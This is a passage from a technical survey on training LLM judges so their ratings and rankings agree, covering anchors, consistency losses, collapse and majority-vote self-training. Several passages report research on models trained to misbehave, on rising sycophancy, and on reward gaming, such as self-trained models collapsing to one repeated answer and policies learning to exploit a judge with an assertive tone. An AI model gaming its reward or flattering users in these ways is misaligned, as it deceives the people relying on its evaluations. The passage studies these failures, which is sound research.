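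Like FixMatch, these methods have a natural anchor, because the clean prompt is more trustworthy than the altered one. Ratings and rankings have no clean version. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar case, where several wordings of a task are equally legitimate. It penalises differences between the model's outputs for each pair of wordings and uses labelled answers to keep the outputs correct. The labels matter because training on agreement alone can make a model consistent but wrong. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model trained this way learned to answer "Yes" to every question.

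Training for consistency can also improve accuracy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that score an attempt at a task against a written instruction. Training one of them to give more consistent scores across paraphrases of the instruction also made its scores more accurate. Paraphrases suit this kind of training because rewording the instruction doesn't change the task.

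Many cues, such as a user's suggestion, are sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four methods on two models. They took questions that the models got wrong without help and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards, correct suggestions had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues explain that a model can satisfy all of these training objectives by ignoring the cue. Two of the methods also removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence when the cue moved from the start of the prompt to the end.

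Like a cue that is sometimes right, the second response in a ranking prompt can give the judge useful evidence, as the conflicting opening dates did in the museum example. Training the judge to bring its ranking closer to the equal ratings it gave earlier would teach it to ignore that evidence.

The anchor can also be bad to begin with. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. One method kept an answer for training only if it agreed with an answer to the same question in another format, either with step-by-step reasoning or as structured data. This method reduced broad misbehaviour in 76% of runs, but all seven methods increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, more often than they reduced it. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often agreed with users' mistakes even on clean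 prompts, whereas Irpan and colleagues began with models that usually answered those prompts well. Training the models on their own answers, with no check for agreement, also reduced some kinds of misbehaviour, so not all of the benefit came from consistency.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place most of these methods under one objective. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

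where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary objective for a model with parameters $\theta$, $\phi$ is 0 when a set of outputs is consistent and −1 when it is not, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. They recommend keeping the ordinary objective because a model can otherwise avoid contradictions by giving cautious, unhelpful answers.

Pres and colleagues also distinguish invariance, where a change to the input should leave the output alone, from equivariance, where it should change the output in a predictable way. For example, paraphrasing a response should leave its score the same, while swapping two responses should change "the first is better" to "the second is better". Moving from ratings to a ranking should also change the output, but the correct change is harder to specify because it depends on the size of the gap between the ratings and on how each format handles ties. A developer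 who wants to reward agreement between ratings and rankings, as *FairJudge* does, has to choose a rule for this change before training begins.

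## Training ratings and rankings to agree

A developer who adopts the odds rule can write it directly into a training objective. Let $p$ be the probability that response $a$ beats response $b$ according to the judge's ratings, and let $q$ be the probability that the judge picks $a$ when it compares the two, averaged over both orders. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_a-s_b}{t}\right).$$

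The label loss penalises verdicts that contradict known answers. $\lambda$ weights the second term, the consistency loss, which is zero only when the ratings and the comparisons imply the same odds. On pairs without labels, only the consistency loss applies, and it contains no information about which response is better.

### Which verdict moves

Write $z=(s_a-s_b)/t$ for the gap between the ratings and $u=\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$ for the log-odds of the ranking. The slopes of the consistency loss are

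$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z}=p-q, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial u}=q(1-q)(u-z),$$

and training moves each quantity in the direction that lowers the loss. In the blue sky example, the judge rated answer A at 8.2 and answer B at 7.6, so with $t=1$ the ratings give A a 65% chance of winning. Suppose the judge picks A in only 20% of comparisons. The slope for the rating gap is 0.45, so training shrinks A's lead. The slope for the ranking is −0.32, so training also makes the judge pick A more often. With no labels, the two verdicts meet somewhere in between, whichever was right.

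The more confident verdict moves less. If the judge picked A in only 1% of comparisons, the slopes would be 0.64 for the ratings and −0.05 for the ranking, so nearly all the movement would be in the ratings. Swapping the two probabilities, to give $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, changes the slopes to 1.19 and −0.64, so the order of the probabilities affects how much each format moves.

The developer can hold either the ratings or the ranking fixed and train only the other. If the ratings are fixed, training changes the ranking until the judge picks A 65% of the time. If the ranking is fixed so that the judge picks A 20% of the time, training lowers A's rating to about 7.2 and raises B's to about 8.6, since a gap of 1.39 points corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 in B's favor. Labels can also determine which format changes. If known answers exist only for comparisons, the label loss keeps the ranking close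 to those answers, and the consistency loss moves the ratings toward agreement with the ranking.

If the anchor records only the winner, training keeps widening the gap between the ratings. With $q$ fixed at 0, the slope for the ratings is $p$, which never reaches zero, so the gap keeps growing, as it did with the first reward that Bai and colleagues tried. Anchoring to a probability avoids this because the slope reaches zero once the gap matches that probability.

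A generative judge samples its verdict as text, so a developer can't differentiate through it and usually trains the judge with a reward instead. With the blue sky ratings fixed, the developer could give a reward of 0.65 for picking A and 0.35 for picking B. But the judge then gets the highest average reward by picking A every time, not 65% of the time. This reward therefore teaches the order rule, even though it uses the odds.

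Training a model's rankings to match its ratings can change the ratings too, because the same weights produce both. A developer who wants a stable reference has to save ratings from a frozen copy of the model, and may also need to add a training penalty to keep the trained model's own ratings from shifting.

### Reference scores as the anchor

*FairJudge* bases both ratings and rankings on scores included in its training data. The data come from existing evaluation records, each with a task, two answers and a score for each answer. The judge first imitates judgments that follow explicit criteria, then learns to prefer judgments that ignore features such as answer order and length. The last stage is reinforcement learning with a "consistency reward".

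The main text of the paper describes this reward as paying for judgments that agree across formats, but the formula in the appendix does something else. A ranking earns 2 if it matches the order of the two reference scores, with a tie counting as correct only when they are equal, and otherwise earns 0. A rating $v$ that the judge gives without an explanation earns

$$\max(0,\; 2-|g-v|),$$

where $g$ is the reference score. The judge's own verdict in the other format appears in neither case, so this is a reward for accuracy in two formats.

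The reward makes ratings and rankings agree only to the extent that both approach the reference scores. Suppose the reference scores are 7 and 6, and the judge correctly ranks the first answer higher. If it rates the answers 6 and 7, each rating earns 1, although together they contradict the ranking. If it rates them 9 and 8, the ratings agree with the ranking but earn nothing. An advantage of this reward is that a mistake in the ratings can't spread to the ranking, though both formats will learn any mistakes in the references.

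On a test set of about 1,000 items, the 8-billion-parameter FairJudge model's ratings and rankings agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The other judges tested, including the far larger DeepSeek-V3, scored between 46.0% and 54.2%. Even FairJudge's ratings and rankings conflicted on more than a third of items.

The ablations, in which the researchers left out one stage at a time, measure how often verdicts match the reference labels:

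| Test set | Base model | Without the last stage | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (human labels) | 69.6% | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| JudgeLM | 73.8% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| FairJudge's own | 66.4% | 68.9% | 71.5% |

The last stage adds 2 to 3 points of accuracy on each test set, and leaving out either of the other stages also lowers accuracy on every test set. But the ablations don't include results for agreement between formats, so they don't show which stage raised it by 4.9 points. The consistency reward may have contributed little to that increase, because accuracy on the same test set also rose by about 5 points, and two formats that both give the correct answer more often will agree more often.

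The consistency result also comes from a test that favours FairJudge. The test items don't appear in its training data, but the same pipeline produced both, as the researchers acknowledge in the paper's conclusion. FairJudge had therefore been trained on the same kinds of task, criteria and score, unlike the general-purpose models. The human labels in the PandaLM set are better evidence that FairJudge's accuracy improved, but the researchers didn't report consistency on that set.

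### The judge's own verdicts as the anchor

A developer without reference scores can use one set of the judge's verdicts to train another. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, did this for judges that check whether a response breaks any of a set of rules. The judge can check the rules one at a time or all together, and its verdict is "yes", "no" or "unsure" either way. The two kinds of check therefore differ in scope rather than format, but the training works as it would for ratings and rankings.

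Liao and colleagues used 57 short rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one test case, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response gave a dose and suggested trying it. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation of the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but reported no violation when given all 57.

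To compare the two procedures, Liao and colleagues combined the single-rule verdicts. The combined verdict was "yes" if the judge found any rule broken, and "unsure" if it found none broken but was unsure about at least one. Across six judges, the whole-ruleset verdict differed from the combined one in roughly 10–30% of cases with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. In nearly all the significant shifts on individual rules, the judge found fewer violations when it saw the whole set.

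Asking the judge for a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict did not reliably reduce inconsistency. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency from 0.628 to 0.472 but raised Claude Haiku 5.5's from 0.586 to 0.615. The overall verdict almost always followed from the individual verdicts, so the judges were combining the rules correctly, but they were judging each rule differently when the others were present.

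Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma-4-31B to bring its whole-ruleset verdicts into line with its single-rule verdicts. Before training, they had the original model judge each rule separately, twice per scenario, and saved the results as the anchor. If $P_i$ gives the share of the two verdicts on rule $i$, the rewards are

$$r(\text{yes})=1-\prod_i P_i(\text{not yes}), \qquad r(\text{no})=\prod_i P_i(\text{no}),$$

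and "unsure" earns whatever remains of 1. Suppose the original model answered "no" twice for 52 rules, and once "yes" and once "no" for the other five. A whole-ruleset verdict of "no" then earns $(1/2)^5$, or 0.03, and "yes" earns 0.97. A few doubtful rules are enough to make "yes" by far the better answer.

The judge received an extra reward of 0.1 for listing a verdict on every rule and 0.3 for an overall verdict that followed from its list. It was also penalized for giving low probability to the original model's answers on single-rule prompts, because training on whole rulesets could otherwise have changed those verdicts too.

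On 500 new scenarios, training reduced inconsistency from 0.709 to 0.375. It changed 36.4% of the whole-ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of the single-rule ones, so the agreement came mostly from changes to the whole-ruleset verdicts, as intended. The trained judge still used all three answers, and its reasoning about a ruleset grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200. The same training made the smaller Qwen3-8B answer "yes" to almost every ruleset.

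These results don't show that the judge became more accurate, because Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare with. They call training single-rule verdicts to match whole-ruleset ones "equally valid", and argue that developers should choose openly between the two directions. One argument for matching the whole-ruleset verdicts is that lawyers read a statute as a whole, and a rule about brevity should sometimes give way to one about thoroughness. But when judges applied the whole ruleset, they were also more lenient about rules that OpenAI does not allow users or developers to override, such as preventing imminent harm. An overseer who cares most about those rules would want to match the stricter single-rule verdicts.

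However, the stricter anchor could produce many false alarms. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of single-rule checks, and these errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false violation in about 44% of scenarios. Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison using the majority verdict of five runs and found a similar level of inconsistency. This makes random variation an unlikely explanation, but a majority vote would not correct a judge that is too strict about the same rule every time.

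Another approach leaves the judge unchanged and uses an automated system to rewrite the rules. The two best rewrites both specified which rules take priority. They made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios consistent, and about 4% inconsistent. Rewriting the rules produces less agreement than training the judge, but people can read the new rules and object to them.

### When the anchor is the worse judge

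Liao and colleagues identify *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) as the closest earlier work. It studies judges that assess one response against a list of criteria. Judging all the criteria in one call is cheaper than judging each one separately, but it changes the verdicts. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdicts on every criterion in both settings for only 36% of conversations. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since repeated runs in the same setting agreed at least 98% of the time.

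The SARA method trains the judge's reasoning and relies on the verdicts to change as a result. The judge writes an assessment of all the criteria, and a program splits it into one passage per criterion. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads each passage with only the relevant criterion in its prompt and gives its own probability for every word. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the teacher's. For the verdicts and formatting, the teacher sees the full list of criteria, so this part of the loss only discourages sudden changes and doesn't directly push a verdict towards the one the judge would give for that criterion alone.

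Unlike Liao and colleagues' anchor, the teacher is not frozen. After each step, its weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the judge's weights $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.999\,\phi + 0.001\,\theta.$$

After 1,000 steps, about 37% of the original weights' contribution remains. Yu and colleagues argue that the slow update prevents the judge from reinforcing its own errors, but it only slows this down, because the teacher eventually follows the judge.

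The gains in consistency were often large. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, Qwen3-8B's verdicts on individual criteria matched across the two settings 91.4% of the time after training, up from 77.4%. Qwen3-14B, trained only on ResearchQA, also improved on a set of general instructions, from 72.2% to 82.0%. Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench, where its verdicts already matched on 88.7% of criteria.

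Yu and colleagues conclude that consistency didn't come at the expense of quality. They base this partly on how often the judges agreed with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, but one of the four judges doesn't fit:

| Judge | One criterion at a time, before | All together, before | All together, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
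| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it judged the criteria together. SARA pulled these verdicts towards an anchor that agreed less often, and most of the advantage disappeared. For the two larger Qwen models, the anchor was slightly better than the original verdicts, and agreement with GPT-4.1 rose slightly. Llama-3.1-8B improved even though its anchor looked worse, so the quality of the anchor doesn't fully explain the results. These comparisons also use GPT-4.1 as the reference, which is itself a judge that can be wrong.

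Yu and colleagues acknowledge that related criteria sometimes provide useful context and that their method can't distinguish such context from interference. Their attention measurements, which show how much a model draws on each part of its text, are consistent with that concern. In ten test cases, the trained judge drew much less on its analysis of the other criteria. This helps when those analyses are distracting, but not when one mentions an error that matters for the next criterion.

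A developer who wants to anchor rankings to ratings, or the reverse, should test both formats on labelled pairs first. Which format makes the better anchor may depend on how the developer collects the verdicts, since Whitehouse and colleagues' larger rating judge caught up with its ranking counterpart only after averaging many scores. An average of many ratings could be a good anchor even if the same judge's single ratings would be a poor one.

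### The same items in both formats

Developers can also train the judge without a consistency loss by giving it the same responses in both formats and choosing labels that can't contradict each other.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) starts with responses labelled by whether they meet a criterion. For each one, a model writes a second response to the same request that differs as little as possible but should get the opposite label. In the paracetamol example, if the criterion is that the dose is safe, the model would change only the dose, from 8 grams to 4. A separate model then compares the two responses in both orders, and the pair enters the training data only if both verdicts match the intended labels. The judge learns to label the original response without seeing the second, and to say which of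 the two meets the criterion.

These pairs are meant to show the judge what decides the label. When two responses differ only in the dose, there is little else that could explain their different labels. Responses to different requests also differ in length, topic and style, so a judge that sees one pass and another fail can't tell which difference was responsible.

Zangooei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately for each of six criteria and tested only its ratings. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the criteria:

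| Training | Score for ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5% |
| Rankings only | 75.9% |
| Ratings only | 87.9% |
| Two separately trained models, merged | 86.6% |
| Both formats together | 90.4% |

Training on rankings alone barely improved the ratings, even though the pairs contained the same original responses. It made the ratings slightly worse on one criterion, whether a tool call had the right parameters. A judge can evidently learn to recognise the better of two responses without learning what standard a single response must meet.

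The established alternative to joint training is merging, in which the developer trains one copy of the model on ratings and another on rankings, then takes a weighted average of their parameters. An earlier study, *Prometheus 2*, found that merging worked better than joint training. Zangooei and colleagues found the opposite on all six criteria, at every merging weight they tried. They propose an explanation based on how sharply each loss rises when a parameter moves away from its best value.

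Consider a single weight whose best value is 0 for ratings and 1 for rankings. An equal merge sets it to 0.5. Joint training instead gives, for losses with curvatures $h_{\text{rate}}$ and $h_{\text{rank}}$ and equal amounts of data,

$$\theta = \frac{h_{\text{rate}}\cdot 0 + h_{\text{rank}}\cdot 1}{h_{\text{rate}}+h_{\text{rank}}}.$$

If the rating loss is nine times as sharply curved as the ranking loss, the result is 0.1, close to the best value for ratings. For a weight that mainly affects rankings, the result would be close to 1. Joint training can make this compromise separately for each weight, while merging applies the same fraction to all. If the curvatures are equal, the two methods give the same result.

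Merging helps in a different way when the two copies learn from unrelated data. Their random errors are then partly independent, so averaging the copies cancels some of the errors. *Prometheus 2* used separate collections of ratings and pairs, which would favour merging. Matched pairs reduce this benefit, because both copies learn from the same responses. This explanation is plausible, but Zangooei and colleagues' main results come only from matched pairs, so they don't test it directly.

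It is also unclear how much of the 2.5-point gain over training on ratings alone comes from the second format. The pairs add new responses with known labels, and the judge might have improved as much by training on those responses one at a time. The researchers tested only ratings, so the results don't show whether the judge's ratings and rankings came to agree.

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from pairs and works towards ratings. Its judge assesses generated images, for which human preferences between two images are easy to find but detailed ratings are not. A larger teacher model sees two images and the human preference, and writes a comparison that explains the preference. The researchers then hide the preference and ask the teacher to infer it with the help of the comparison. About 72% of the comparisons pass this check.

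The teacher next rates each image alone, scoring several qualities from 1 to 4. It is given the comparison as a hint, so the human preference that guided the comparison also guides the ratings. A smaller model learns from both the comparisons and the ratings, but without the preferences or hints. Wang, Wei and colleagues added the ratings because a model trained only on pairs often fails to critique a single image.

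The resulting judge matched human preferences on 80.1% of edited-image pairs in one benchmark. A model of the same size that learned from the teacher without the preferences reached 62.8%. The gap is evidence for the method as a whole, but the benchmark measures accuracy on pairs and doesn't isolate the effect of the step from comparisons to ratings.

That step has two weaknesses. Even with a hint, the teacher may not give the preferred image the higher rating, so a developer would have to check the order of the ratings before training on them. The hint may also describe something that can only be seen by comparison. In the museum example, where two answers gave different opening dates, a teacher with the hint could mark down the incorrect answer. The smaller model would then learn to give a low rating to an answer that shows no sign of the error on its own.

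## How agreement can spread one format's errors

When an evaluator's ratings follow its rankings, they copy the rankings' mistakes as well as the correct verdicts. A consistency loss can't distinguish mistakes from correct verdicts because it measures only how far apart the verdicts are. If answer A is better, the loss is zero whether both formats give it a 90% chance of winning or both give it a 10% chance, so the loss doesn't correct the wrong verdicts in the second case.

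### Three forms of collapse

An evaluator can reach full agreement across formats without getting any better at telling good responses from bad ones. This is called collapse, and it takes three forms.

The simplest way for a judge to be consistent without assessing anything is to give every response the same verdict. A judge that rates every response 7 and calls every comparison a tie never contradicts itself. A judge that rates everything 7 but always picks the response shown first also has zero consistency loss if each pair is shown in both orders. Equal ratings imply that each response should win half the time, and each one does.

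Collapse is harder to notice when training makes the more accurate format match the less accurate one. The judge looks normal because its verdicts still vary from response to response, but some verdicts that used to be right are now wrong.

A judge can also make a shared error, which is the same mistake in both formats. If it already favours longer answers in both, the consistency loss doesn't correct that bias because the verdicts already agree. Training also creates new shared errors when it copies a mistake from one format to the other.

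### What copying costs

Suppose a judge's ratings identify the better response on 80% of pairs and its rankings on 70%, with no ties and independent errors. Both formats are right on 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 6% (0.2 × 0.3), so they agree on 62%. They disagree on the other 38%, which consists of the 24% of pairs where only the ratings are right and the 14% where only the rankings are right.

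If the evaluator is trained to make its ratings match its rankings, the ratings become correct on the 14% and wrong on the 24%, so their accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Training the rankings to match the ratings instead raises the rankings' accuracy to 80%. The table also includes two other ways to settle the disagreements.

| Training | Agreement | Rating accuracy | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
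| None | 62% | 80% | 70% |
| Ratings copy rankings | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Rankings copy ratings | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Each format gives way half the time | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| A correct label settles every disagreement | 100% | 94% | 94% |

A developer who tracked only agreement could not tell the last four rows apart. Copying also hides mistakes. Before training, at least one format is wrong on 44% of pairs, and the formats disagree on most of these, so the developer knows which pairs to check. After the ratings copy the rankings, both formats are wrong on 30% of pairs, and the developer can't find these by looking for disagreement because the formats agree on all of them.

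In practice, errors are rarely independent. Suppose the ratings are wrong on 20% of pairs, and the rankings are wrong on those same pairs plus another 10%. The formats then agree on 90% of pairs, and correctly labeling every disagreement could raise accuracy to at most 80%, because both formats are wrong on the remaining 20%.

### Errors that belong to one format

Ratings are the better format in the example, and some evidence supports this. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a change of style could reverse a judge's preference. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots, and recorded which answer each of four open-weight judges preferred. A model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, learned or flattering, with instructions to keep the factual content, including any mistakes. The rewrites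 reversed about 35% of preferences when the judges compared the answers, but 9% when they rated each one alone. The gap was widest for Llama-3.3-70B, where an assertive tone reversed 42.5% of preferences in comparisons and 7% in ratings.

A low reversal rate does not prove that ratings are accurate, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would never reverse a verdict. A second test by Tripathi and colleagues addresses this by using requests with three formatting rules, such as the number of paragraphs, so that a program could check which answers complied. When the researchers gave an assertive tone to an answer that broke one or two rules, two large judges became much worse at ranking it below a compliant answer, but their ratings remained about as accurate as before. The judges in these tests did not explain their verdicts first, and doing so might have helped.

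Rankings can also be unreliable when a judge orders three responses at once. In the same study, replacing the third response reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases. A rating of one response doesn't depend on other responses, but it would if the judge learned to match its ratings to these rankings.

In *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025), the better format depended on the test. One test set, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more impressive but does not. The other consists of ordinary MT-Bench answers with human preferences. The table shows how often each format matched the human label:

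| Judge | Adversarial, ratings | Adversarial, rankings | MT-Bench, ratings | MT-Bench, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Ratings did better than rankings on the adversarial pairs but worse on the ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, except with Llama-3.1-8B, whose ratings did better on both. The advantage of rankings on MT-Bench may be partly due to the scoring method. The researchers used the judges' raw scores on MT-Bench, which often tie, but used probability-weighted averages on the adversarial pairs.

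Writing out the reasoning first again did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 63.0%. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge then chose. In those cases the critique was better than the ranking. Training critiques to support rankings could remove this accurate criticism, as in the paracetamol example.

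Besides producing ties, ratings have biases of their own. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judges and found that their scores were inflated and bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look good in isolation. Rankings that copied these ratings would lose real distinctions between responses. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that swapping the order of two search results changed which one the judge preferred in roughly 24–45% of pairs. When the preference stayed the same, it was right more than 85% of the time.

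Bansal, Dang and Grover (2024) found in *Peering Through Preferences* that human annotators gave denser responses higher ratings but preferred the more accurate response when they compared two. Style influenced their ratings more than their comparisons, the reverse of what Tripathi and colleagues found in models. A developer who anchors a judge to human ratings could therefore pass on a bias that using human comparisons would have avoided.

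### Training on majority votes

Most evidence about prolonged training for agreement comes from models that solve mathematics problems and are rewarded for matching their own majority vote, as in TTRL. This training rewards agreement within one format, but it has the same weakness as training for agreement between ratings and rankings, because the target comes from the model's own outputs.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, and its accuracy on new problems roughly doubled at its peak. On a hard set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving. The reward jumped when accuracy fell, because the model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat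 and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, since identical answers always match the majority.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward can lock in a wrong majority on a single problem. *From the Inside Out* (2026) observed a similar effect on competition problems. Agreement among a model's answers rose much faster when the model was trained on majority votes than on true labels, with no matching gain in accuracy.

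Later studies suggest that the outcome depends mainly on the model's starting point. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that a model can compute from its own votes or confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing depended more on the original model than on the training settings. The paper attributes this to the rewards making a model more certain of the answers it already favoured, which helps only if its confident answers are usually right. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), majority votes improved only models with extra mathematical training. A general model with 3 billion parameters gained for a while on science questions, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps.

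Judges can also get worse in ways that an average score doesn't show. In Liang and colleagues' ConsistRM experiments, plain majority voting slightly raised Qwen3-8B's average score, but its score on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of real-world task, fell from 78.8 to 74.2.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) looked for such hidden damage in mathematics by tracking each problem separately. Across three models, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. For Llama-3.2-3B on one benchmark, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems and only 0.2% became solved, yet average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The comparison makes the damage look worse than it was because it includes any loss of accuracy but only those gains that took a problem from unsolved to solved. Some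 of the damaged problems must still have been answered correctly some of the time, since the average could not have exceeded 46% if all of them had ended up fully wrong.

The damage was usually permanent. While the majority answer to a problem was still changing from step to step, 41.1% of this model's samples contained the correct answer. Once the majority stopped changing, only 3.3% did, which left almost no correct answers to reward.

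### Random errors and shared ones

Accuracy rises even though majority votes reward many wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that this happens because each training step combines hundreds of problems, so a wrong label on one of them has little effect. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions mostly cancel out, while correct labels tend to push it in a common direction. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

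To test the explanation, Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels in two ways and measured the direction of the resulting update. A value of 1 means the same direction as training on true labels, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative value means the model moves away from the correct answers. Flipping 20% of the labels at random gave 1.01, within the margin of error of 1. They also flipped labels by a rule that removed the reward from the longest correct answers and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones, which produced a value of 0.29 when 20% of the labels were flipped and −0.13 when 31% were.

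This matters for ratings and rankings because a format's biases resemble the rule more than the random flips. If rankings favour an assertive tone on every subject, ratings trained to copy them will learn the same error from pair after pair. A ranking that is wrong on 30% of pairs for unrelated reasons may be a better anchor than one that is wrong on 20% because it favours length. But the size of the bias matters too. A learned reward model, whose errors also shared a direction, still scored 0.98 on this measure.

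Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse after hundreds. Even in that short run, training on true labels raised the accuracy of the majority answer on a mathematics benchmark from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority votes raised it to only 77.2%.

### Labelled data and the choice of anchor

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that refinements to majority voting make it less likely to reinforce mistakes, but still base the reward on the model's own answers. Labelled data are the only safeguard discussed here that adds outside information about which response is better. They also penalise an evaluator that always gives the same verdict, even if its verdicts agree across formats.

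A small number of labels can be enough. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their problems and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked, which kept the model close to its best on the other test sets. In the copying example, the ratings would match more labels than the rankings about 85% of the time with 50 labelled pairs, and about 99% of the time with 200. Some labels can also be wrong. When Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 30% of true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, most results stayed close to those with clean labels.

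But labels don't reveal every error. A labelled set of mathematics answers might miss a loss like the one on RMB, and annotators who prefer long answers will approve a judge with the same preference. The independent check that Zangooei and colleagues ran on their synthetic pairs guards against the judge's mistakes, but not against biases the judge shares with the model that did the checking.

A labelled set for each kind of task also lets developers choose a different anchor for each. For GPT-4o-mini, copying the rankings everywhere would make the ratings 10 points worse on the adversarial pairs, and copying the ratings everywhere would make the rankings 5.5 points worse on MT-Bench. Using the better format as the anchor for each task avoids both losses.

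The choice of anchor may not stay right during reinforcement learning. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote answers from the three lowest-ranked models in an assertive tone, those models rose sharply in a leaderboard based on comparisons and much less in one based on ratings. A model in training could learn to exploit a ranking judge in the same way, and its ordinary answers would then come to resemble the adversarial rewrites. The developer would have to retest the anchor on recent outputs.

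One alternative, Jeong and colleagues' PrePair, uses both formats without rewarding agreement. The judge assesses each answer separately, then compares the answers with both assessments in view. Across six judges, average accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 59.5% to 70.6%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 70.8%, higher than its ratings (61.4%) or its ordinary rankings (48.6%). On MT-Bench, the method made little difference for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini did 3 points worse.

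### Limits on drift

A developer can also limit how far training moves the judge, as Liao and colleagues did with their saved verdicts. The usual method is to penalize the distance between the trained model's probabilities and the original's. Shafayat and colleagues did this with a penalty weight of 0.001, but their model still collapsed. A heavier penalty might have prevented this, but it would also have slowed useful changes.

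When Shafayat and colleagues fixed the labels by taking majority votes once, from the original model, training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Fixed labels protect against collapse because a model can't increase its reward by giving every problem the same answer. However, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model moved training much less in the right direction than votes from the current one, even though the labels were nearly as accurate. They recommend fresh votes and varied prompts so that the same mistakes don't return at every step. Fixed labels may therefore teach the original model's errors more thoroughly.

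Lin and colleagues intervene on individual problems instead. They track how often the majority answer changes, which requires no labels, and reduce the reward while it keeps changing. Answers with at least a quarter of the votes also earn a small reward, and training often skips problems where one answer has taken over after a period of competition. For Llama-3.2-3B, these measures cut the share of damaged problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2%. The method still doesn't check whether the answer that took over is right.

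### Checks on the spread of verdicts

A judge can look reliable simply because it gives everything the same verdict. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Jhen-Ke Lin, 2026), six judges graded answers to exam questions. On questions whose source published no detailed marking scheme, the average scores of different answers had a standard deviation of only 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 on the other questions. Scores on the questions without a detailed scheme also varied least between repeated gradings, because every answer got nearly the same mark.

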